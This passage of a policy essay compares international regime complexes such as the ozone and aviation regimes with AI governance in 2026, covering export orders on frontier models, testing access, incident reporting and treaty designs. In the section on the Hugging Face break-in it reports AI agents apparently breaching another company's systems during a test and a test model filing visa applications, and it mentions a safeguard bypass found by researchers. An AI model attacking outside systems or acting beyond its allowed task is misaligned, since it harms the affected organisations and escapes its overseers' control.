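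In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed phasing down HFCs through the ozone treaty. India, China and others objected that HFCs were a climate problem and belonged in the climate talks, where rich countries had heavier obligations. An understanding between the American and Chinese presidents in 2013 helped to break the deadlock, and in October 2016 the treaty's members adopted the phase-down as the Kigali Amendment.

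Richer countries began cutting their use of HFCs in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, and a smaller group, including India, must do so in 2028. The amendment also has a savings clause that keeps HFCs subject to states' duties under the climate agreements.

HFCs had come into commercial use around 1990, so the gap lasted about 26 years, including seven after the first formal proposal to close it. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out under the ozone treaty has done the climate a lot of good. That may be one reason the harm from their replacements attracted so little attention at first.

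Johnson and Urpelainen's theory fits the outcome quite well, because the harm that one regime caused to the other eventually led states to partly integrate the two. States moved one family of chemicals to the treaty that already had the means to control it, which was a much smaller step than merging the regimes.

### Who counts a flight between two countries?

Aviation shows a different kind of failure, in which the responsible institution took a very long time to act. Governments could not agree which country should count the emissions from an international flight, so they left these emissions out of national targets. The Kyoto Protocol instead asked richer countries to limit them through ICAO.

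ICAO seemed a sensible choice to limit aviation emissions because it had set standards for aircraft for half a century, but the task was unlike most of its work. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) mentions air traffic control as a straightforward coordination problem that one regime can handle, because everyone gains from following the same procedure. Emissions limits, however, cost airlines money, and governments disagree about who should pay. This is partial fit of the second kind, since ICAO had the right expertise but its members lacked the shared interest that had made its other standards work.

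The climate and aviation regimes also had conflicting principles. Climate agreements called for rich countries to act first, whereas the aviation convention calls for states to treat airlines alike whatever their nationality. Governments that disliked a proposal could usually cite one principle or the other against it.

The European Union eventually stopped waiting for a global agreement and, from 2012, required airlines to hold permits for the emissions of any flight into or out of its territory, including the part outside European airspace. The United States passed a law that allowed its government to forbid American airlines from taking part, and China told its airlines not to join without permission. The EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents while ICAO negotiated a global scheme. In October 2016, nine days before the Kigali Amendment, ICAO's members agreed on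 a scheme.

The airline offsetting scheme was adopted 19 years after Kyoto and did not begin until 2021. Under it, airlines must buy credits for emissions above a baseline, but they do not have to cut their own emissions. Participation is voluntary until 2027. For the first three years the baseline was the 2019 level, and because the pandemic had reduced traffic, airlines had nothing to offset. The scheme is a weak fix compared with Kigali, which requires actual cuts in a product.

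Europe acted unilaterally in a field that ICAO was supposed to govern, and this caused a conflict, as pessimists would expect. It also seems to have sped up an agreement at ICAO, though ICAO might have reached one anyway. This case suggests that the freedom to act outside an institution can push it to take up a task it has delayed, especially if the government using that freedom controls a large market. The same freedom also let Europe's critics insist on a weaker scheme.

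Neither gap would have appeared in a dataset of open conflicts for most of the time it existed, because nobody was yet arguing over rival norms. Research on regime complexes concentrates on institutions that interfere with each other. A combined design for AI also needs someone to notice a harm that neither of two institutions covers, even though both are doing their jobs properly.

### Would a planned complex do better?

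Alter and Raustiala note that regime complexes are more often accidental than intended. A designer who considers all the institutions from the start can avoid some of the confusion by giving each one a separate job, writing the savings clauses in advance, and saying whose rules prevail. States have occasionally settled whose rules prevail when creating an institution. For example, they designed APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, to be subordinate to world trade rules.

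Henning and Pratt find that authority among institutions emerges more often from their dealings with one another than from a plan, and that states go on contesting it. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the established body in its field until developed countries moved patent negotiations to the trade talks in the 1980s and 1990s. A government that lost an argument in an AI institution could likewise take the issue to another, whatever rank the founding documents gave the first.

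Accidental complexes arise from disagreement among governments, which makes them hard to compare with a planned design for AI. If governments agreed on a complete design, they would already have the consensus that makes overlap fairly harmless, and the record of existing complexes would be too pessimistic a guide. If they adopted only the parts each could accept, the result would look much more like the seed rules. Existing rules would also constrain the designers, as earlier agreements constrained the TRIPS negotiators.

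The HFC case shows that planning can leave gaps between institutions, since governments designed both regimes deliberately. Scientists knew early on that HFCs would warm the climate, and the main difficulty was that nobody was responsible for acting on it. Governments could give one AI institution the task of checking how each body's rules affect the others' work, and let members add new subjects without negotiating a new treaty. Even so, an agreement on HFCs took seven years from the first proposal, under a treaty that already had a working amendment procedure, and ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

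Pratt's result probably carries over best to a planned complex, because it concerns what governments do once several institutions exist, regardless of their origin. The designers of a strict AI certifier could not stop a government from founding a lax one. They could try to make the strict certificate more valuable, for example by persuading large markets to accept only that one, but they would have to do this before the lax certifier opened.

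## Do the AI institutions that exist in 2026 work together?

Governments have not adopted any of the combined designs, but by December 2026 they had built most of the parts separately. Nobody planned these bodies as one system, so they are a harder test of whether the parts can work together than a designed combination would be. They are also the only test available, and several events in 2026 showed what happens when one body has to act on another's work.

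### Who does what

| Function | Who performs it | Who must act on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The UN scientific panel; the International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Global Dialogue and the AI summits, none of which has to respond |
| Set rules | The EU; California and New York; standards bodies; the companies that signed the White House accord | Developers, who have a legal duty only under the EU and state laws |
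| Test | Britain's AI Security Institute; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The developer, voluntarily, unless a government steps in |
| Control inputs | The US Commerce Department | Chip exporters, who need licences |
| Investigate incidents | The developer and outside evaluators; sometimes Congress or a regulator | Nobody in particular |
| Enforce | The European Commission; California's attorney general; the US Commerce Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The developer, if it is within the enforcer's reach |

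Every legal duty in the last column comes from the EU or an American government. Nobody has to act on what wider international bodies produce.

Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* traces how several institutions took up AI at once and how the race to regulate it produced no central regulator. Geith describes a regime complex by its scale (roughly, how many institutions it has), diversity (how much they differ), density (how closely they connect) and hierarchy (whether some outrank others), and maps the AI complex from 2015 to 2024. It has grown since, but it still has almost no hierarchy. In 2026 the US government often made the final decision anyway, because most of the leading developers are American.

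### An export order in place of a certificate

The United States began restricting finished models before it had a rule that covered them. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported on 1 May that the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Officials seem to have feared that the model would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both new customers and the government. Anthropic could in theory have refused, because the White House had no specific legal power to block a release. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

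On 12 June the Commerce Department used a legal power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, and a smaller group used Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

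Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no specific details of its concern. American and British government testers had helped probe the safeguards before the launch.

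The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Under terms that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set out in a letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

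The government was acting as a certifier without a published standard. Anthropic learned after the launch that its model was unacceptable, and it negotiated the conditions for restoring access while the model was switched off.

The test results make the decision harder to understand. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were strong, either the suspension was unnecessary or CAISI's tests did not measure what had worried the government. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because this account of the results comes from Anthropic, whose product was being tested. CAISI and the officials who control exports are both part of the Commerce Department, so the problem did not come from a split between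 departments. Officials had no published rule for which test results should stop a release.

Export law was also an awkward tool for this because it restricts who may receive a product, whereas a safety certificate depends on what the product can do. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a foreign safety researcher on Anthropic's staff could not. The order applied to only one developer, although Anthropic said that less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities.

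Still, the order worked quickly, and no international body could have done the same. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., switched the models off, and had permission to restore them less than three weeks later. OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

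A proposed law would give such decisions a firmer legal basis. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported in July that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The weakness that Amazon found would probably not have met that standard. In the same week, CAISI's director resigned after three months in the job.

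### Britain's lost access

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop AI safety tests together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that in August the two companies agreed to let the American institute test their models before and after release. The institute planned to involve its British counterpart when it gave the companies feedback. The companies' agreements were not legally binding.

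In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that officials told OpenAI and Anthropic to wait until American authorities had judged the models secure. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with the institute and did not explain why. The institute had helped test Fable 5 a few months earlier.

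The White House reversed the policy in October. The Telegraph broke the news on 11 October. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reports that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the change the next day. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles, where ministers had talked to technology executives. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

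The two institutes could not reliably back each other up, because the government that runs one of them could cut off the other. Britain also lacked the leverage of the regulators that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, because it has no law requiring a model to be tested before it is sold. Such a law would give Britain some leverage, though a developer under pressure from Washington might choose not to sell the model there.

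### Who answered for the Hugging Face break-in?

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not discover until four days later that its own AI agents had probably done it during a test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI investigated its own conduct. METR and Redwood Research, two private organisations that study AI risks, published reports alongside OpenAI's on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Neither organisation had the legal power to demand records from OpenAI, nor did the UN panel, which published its brief in September.

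Investigators with legal powers got involved later. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of that month, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency, which can demand documents from companies, was investigating several AI companies. But Axios reported that this investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it was not a response to the incident.

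In July it was unclear who could make OpenAI fix the problem. The European Commission's powers did not begin until August. California's definition of a reportable incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in at another company might not count. OpenAI chose to pause some of its training for two weeks in August.

The federal government started to fill this gap in October, when President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials to coordinate AI policy. The Force soon declared that reporting and remedying incidents was a mandatory national security duty, but did not specify how it would monitor or punish companies, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, was still discussing mandatory reporting as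 a possibility on 17 October. The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline is around the start of February 2027, more than six months after the break-in.

The task force's leaders intend to rely on existing law. Scott Kupor, the vice chair, wants the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to coordinate their enforcement. Legal experts doubt that this will be easy, since legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*. Kupor has also suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials can still check the results themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would give officials a role in checking the auditors,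 which the White House accord does not.

A smaller incident shows how the new arrangement might work. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website between May and August. Officials processed none of them, and Clayton said that the Force had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat. The response was sensible, but it depended on Anthropic noticing the incident and choosing to report it.

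About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a more formal system in an open letter on 13 October. They asked for an international body that would set standards for containing models with hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Developers would report every security incident that involved a containment failure, and the reports would eventually become public so that others could learn from them, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Until the body existed, the scientists wanted developers to keep frontier models under independent oversight and, at first, isolated from outside networks.

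Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The disagreement is therefore partly over whether ordinary engineering failures need an international body. Aviation investigators routinely deal with such failures. But the registry would also need to require developers to report incidents. Otherwise it would mostly contain those that developers chose to disclose or that victims discovered.

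### Which forum will matter?

The scientists' body would be added to the many AI institutions that already exist. Several governments now want to lead international discussion of AI, and each prefers a forum where its position is strong.

| Forum | Who takes part | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states may attend | A summary that records their differences |
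| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China and 28 other founding members | A founding agreement |
| US–China dialogue on "superintelligence" | The two governments | Plans for a channel to report serious incidents |
| G20 | The largest economies | No AI body; Britain wants a pact in November 2027 |
| Canada's "technology stability board" | Nobody yet | An idea that a minister has floated |

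The US objection is long-standing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government supported cooperation between like-minded countries but complained that many international efforts had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct or had come under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September 2026 that the United States would press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

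The United States is nevertheless willing to talk to China directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House said that a new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. None of these aims requires a standard that a third party could enforce.

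The two leaders also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. An unwritten promise is hard to check, and each side can later remember it differently. But the talks cover a subject that governments barred the UN panel from assessing, so the two forums complement each other in this respect.

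The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could become a partner or a rival of the UN Dialogue. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue's first session ended in Geneva. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) reports that the members committed WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and is unlikely to stress tensions with the UN. Of the members Xinhua names, which include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, only China is home to a leading AI developer.

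WAICO could complement the UN Dialogue by concentrating on training and access, which developing countries want and the Dialogue has not delivered. The World Bank and China's infrastructure bank are a precedent, since they have mostly complemented each other. But if WAICO began to certify models or regulators against a loose standard, Pratt's theory predicts that some governments would choose its approval over a stricter one.

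Britain is trying to position itself between the United States and China. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants it to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency this month, and he hopes to agree what he calls a pact at the group's summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico. His model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. But Burnham would need the consent of both countries, and Politico expected little progress at this month's summit in Miami.

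Companies are happier with softer commitments. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others attended the launch of King Charles's Dumfries House Principles for AI, which call for developers and deployers to share a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles have industry backing and are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

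The most ambitious idea in the table comes from Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, who suggested a board that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and collect incident reports. Its name and purpose resemble those of the Geotechnology Stability Board that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed in 2023. The EU seems to see less need for anything new. Henna Virkkunen, who leads its technology policy, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

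These governments are competing over which AI forum will eventually have the power to grant or refuse things they badly want. No forum has that power now, so they are not yet forum shopping in the strict sense. The competition does less damage for now than contradictory rules would, but it takes up the time of the same few officials and gives each government a reason to hold back from the others' projects.

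### Which gaps come from combining?

Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, call the present arrangements a weak regime complex. They attribute this weakness to AI's central place in competition between states, badly functioning international institutions, and disagreement over priorities. They recommend strengthening the existing institutions and the coordination between them. Of the three obstacles, better design could directly fix only the badly functioning institutions.

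A single agency with the same member states, and only the powers they were willing to give it, would close some of this year's gaps, which come from dividing the work among several bodies. Incident reports now go to California, Brussels, the White House's Force or the affected organisation, depending on the incident, and no office sees them all. The agency would record them all in one registry. It could also take its test criteria directly from its own assessments, whereas the UN panel's reports go to a forum that runs no tests.

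The same agency would probably have lost access to Mythos 5.1, just as the British institute did. The White House wanted American officials to see new models first, and it would have had at least as much reason to keep them from an agency in which China had a vote. A treaty could have made the refusal a public breach, but only if the United States had ratified it. The agency would also have had no power over developers in a country that did not join. Any design would have these gaps as long as the two countries with the leading developers treat their models as strategic assets.

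Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened inside the United States, and neither foreign governments nor overlap between international bodies caused them. Officials suspended a model without a published standard, asked companies for favours that the law did not require, and had no clear procedure when an American company's agents attacked another company. Congress could deal with much of this by passing a law that defines when the government may suspend a model, requires developers to report incidents and protects allied testers' access. The Frontier Act covers the first of these. Such a law would not bind Chinese developers, but it would cover most of the companies that the other institutions now depend on for evidence.

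## Would one central body do better than several linked ones?

A single AI agency might have closed some, but not all, of the gaps exposed in 2026. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other regimes to weigh one body against several in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They define governance as centralised to the extent that a single umbrella body has authority over an issue. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while environmental policy is not.

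### Six considerations

| Consideration | Which side it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, overstretch small delegations |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 from 1986 |
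| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Rich countries moved patent rules to the WTO; campaigners took landmines out of a stalled forum and won a ban |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Many separate trade treaties merged into the WTO, but this took decades |

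The WTO example shows that a central body can have real power, but it is a mixed argument for centralisation, because fear of WTO rules discouraged other treaties from using trade restrictions, which had worked for ozone. The efficiency argument is simpler. Several AI bodies would all have to hire from the same small pool of machine-learning experts, and charities and poor countries would have more meetings than they could afford to attend.

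The tariff talks are weaker evidence than they seem. Both rounds took place under the same trade regime, so they suggest that large memberships slow negotiations, whether or not one body is in charge. A central AI body with ten members might therefore move quite fast. The later round also covered much more than tariffs.

A better argument against a single central body is that it can be brittle. Cihon and colleagues point out that the International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own rule-making in the 1990s, and that an ineffective central body can block better efforts. They argue that a decentralised system would fail in the same way only if all its institutions broke or stopped adapting at once. That holds only where the institutions can back one another up.

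They also doubt that a central body could have both strict rules and wide membership. Separate agreements let a powerful state accept some obligations and refuse others. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol but led a partnership of Asian and Pacific countries that made non-binding climate commitments, and some scholars think this helped.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They deliberately compared the options in the abstract, so their answer unsurprisingly depends heavily on the details. For the time being, they recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps by themselves. Six years later, those bodies have mostly not filled the gaps, at least for incident reporting.

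### Blocked, captured or split

Cihon and colleagues rely heavily on the WTO as an example of a powerful central body. Two months before their paper came out, the WTO's appeals court stopped working because one member, the United States, had blocked the appointment of new judges until too few remained to hear a case. Since then, a government that loses a first ruling has been able to avoid a binding result by appealing to a court that cannot hear the case. The European Union, China, Canada and others agreed in 2020 to use a substitute appeals procedure among themselves. In 2025 the World Internet Conference still recommended the WTO's binding dispute settlement as a source of ideas for AI.

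A second forum can also help when the first is stuck. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. But the treaty has still not entered into force, partly because it needs India's ratification.

Both a central body and a set of linked ones risk capture, meaning that they come to serve the interests they are supposed to regulate. A single institution gives companies one place to lobby. Cihon and colleagues mention accusations that companies had undue influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. With a dozen bodies, only rich states and large companies can afford to send people to every meeting. Leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN forums the same priority.

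The best recent argument for a common structure is that it might keep rival blocs from writing separate treaties. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warned that existing trends could lead to two. The United States and its allies might write one about model safety, with obligations light enough to preserve their lead, while China and countries that felt excluded might write another about sharing benefits. China and 28 other states have since founded WAICO, which partly supports the warning, although there is no American-led treaty and WAICO has yet to set strict obligations. A shared treaty might have kept both groups together, but it would also have given each more chances to block the other.

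### The Montreal Protocol under one roof

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best case for combining several functions in one treaty. Its expert panels report to the same members who set the controls. The members can also restrict trade with non-members and pay poorer countries to comply.

The Montreal Protocol limits each country's consumption of listed chemicals, defined as production plus imports minus exports. If its assessment panels report that faster cuts are possible, the members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote binds even those who voted against, with no new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. This compromise is useful for any treaty about a changing technology, because states consent once to the subject and then let a majority adjust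 the numbers.

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made staying outside the treaty unattractive. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The treaty required members to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but in 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. The trade condition that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would face the same difficulty, since it covers goods whose supply chains used uncertified AI.

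The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year delay and, from 1990, a fund through which richer members paid the extra cost of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals. Members agreed on the fund at the same meeting that strengthened the controls, so governments could trade stricter controls for funding. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. When Russia admitted it would miss the 1996 deadline, members tied financial help to a new timetable, and Russia ended CFC production in 2000.

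The Montreal Protocol worked partly because few companies made CFCs. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply. The AI industry is quite similar, since very few companies make advanced chips or train the leading models.

The comparison with CFCs fails because dangerous AI abilities are harder to replace. People wanted cold food, and other chemicals could keep it cold. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the one customers want. A model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders and attackers for the same reason, and a version that cannot find them is no replacement. Filters that separate good customers from bad ones are a partial substitute, but they are less reliable than removing chlorine from a refrigerant.

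American estimates in the 1980s put the benefits of cutting CFCs far above the costs, even if the United States acted alone. The United States therefore had little reason to cheat and could credibly threaten countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think that slowing its own AI companies would be worthwhile unless the other did the same.

Finally, outsiders could check the treaty's results by measuring the air, but nothing similar would reveal a secret AI model. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government took action, and emissions fell. The treaty has no inspectors, but anyone with the right instruments could discover that countries' declarations were incomplete.

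The voting rule and the fund would be easier to copy than the trade ban because they do not depend on substitutes or atmospheric sampling. The fund needs only donors willing to pay for something that might help a competitor.

### A framework convention

If governments will not create a central body, they can link separate ones. A framework convention does this with a broad first treaty followed by more specific ones, called protocols. The first treaty sets objectives and general duties and creates a regular conference of its members. Usually only those members can join the protocols.

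The main weakness of a framework convention is delay. Villalobos and Maas calculate that the Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent ozone convention, but it had the unusual advantages described earlier. A state may also favor a framework convention because it is not ready to accept anything specific. Different states may then ratify different protocols, which brings back the fragmentation that the convention was meant to prevent.

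The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, already has a framework convention on AI. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), negotiations began in 2022 and took about two years, and states outside Europe can join. In *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2025), Hoxtell argues that the EU should use the convention to strengthen global governance. But Villalobos and Maas object that it makes exceptions for national security, defence, private companies and work done before a system's release, which together cover much of frontier AI. New members also need the unanimous consent of existing ones.

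*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sketches a global convention with nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to military use. The first would be a safety protocol that sorts AI systems into four tiers.

- Systems with negligible global risk would face no common rules.
- Those with manageable risk would need a licence under common standards.
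- Where the risk was higher but still tolerable, only a joint international laboratory could develop and run the system.
- Nobody could develop a system that posed an unacceptable risk until adequate safety methods existed.

Five bodies would run the protocol. A scientific commission would estimate the risks, a council of governments would set the limits, and an agency would write the licensing standards, accredit national regulators and monitor states. A laboratory could train a restricted system only if the agency recommended it and the council approved. An adjudicator would settle disputes and recommend penalties to the council. The plan makes clear how the bodies would act on each other's work, but the council would make nearly every important decision, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say how it would vote. They admit that the plan needs an arguably unprecedented degree of cooperation.

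A hybrid might reduce the delay. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* favours a wide convention with specific duties where states already agree. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this, with detailed rules on shipping waste across borders and a promise to settle liability later. Governments adopted the liability protocol in 1999, but it had not taken effect more than twenty years later.

### Shared thresholds and binding triggers

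Separate bodies can use one another's work more easily if they measure the same thing. Customs officers in more than 200 countries and territories classify goods with the same product codes, so trade agreements and environmental treaties can refer to those codes instead of inventing their own. But the codes change only about every five years, and individual hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) did not get their own codes until 2022.

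AI rules already use different thresholds. California's law covers models above 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ falls under the EU's threshold rules but not California's. Treaty proposals vary even more. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousand-fold range. They also cite researchers who would revise the number as often as every couple of months, because better algorithms need less compute. A threshold shared by several treaties would be harder to revise that often, unless all of them let one body set it.

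A trigger clause obliges one body to act on another's finding. Its strength depends on what happens if that body doesn't act. The Security Council can ignore an IAEA report, but under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so a trigger can stop a veto from blocking sanctions but can't make governments comply.

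Under the conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, government safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that its developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and it would need both the United States and China. Unlike the plan of Cass-Beggs and colleagues, it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

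The member states would enforce the pause themselves, so the treaty is weakest where a government is protecting its own leading company. It also depends on the institutes being free to report what they find and on other countries accepting their results, and the events of 2026 gave reasons to doubt both.

The test behind the trigger may be an even harder problem. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. They also discuss Luca Righetti's argument that failing a test of a dangerous ability is good evidence that a model is safe in that respect, but passing it does not show that the model is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still not help a novice to build a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts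 could build a weapon with a model's help. Others would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, although nobody can yet fully do this. The choice determines what the trigger does when the evidence is unclear, which will probably be most of the time.

A weaker trigger requires only a response. British law, for example, obliges the government to respond to its climate advisers' annual progress report. The government can reject the advice, but it has to do so in public. A similar duty to respond would suit the UN's AI panel better than an automatic sanction, because the panel sees so little evidence from companies.

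### Market access

A state can make access to its market depend on a rule that another body sets or checks, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. Such conditions can conflict with trade law. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. The WTO's appeals court ruled in 1998 that the ban had a legitimate aim but had been applied unfairly, and it accepted a revised version in 2001. A trade condition on AI would therefore need to treat similar countries alike, which a rule aimed mainly at China might not do.

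Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. This finding supports giving an AI agreement some economic force, but does not show that adding a trade penalty to a safety treaty would make it work like a trade treaty. The states most worried about AI might also be reluctant to give up the AI products that the penalty would cover.

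### One registry and one secretariat

A common incident registry would give every body the same evidence. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments quickly agreed on a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The IAEA helped develop a scale from 0 to 7 for rating accidents. The World Internet Conference suggests both the convention and the scale as models for AI.

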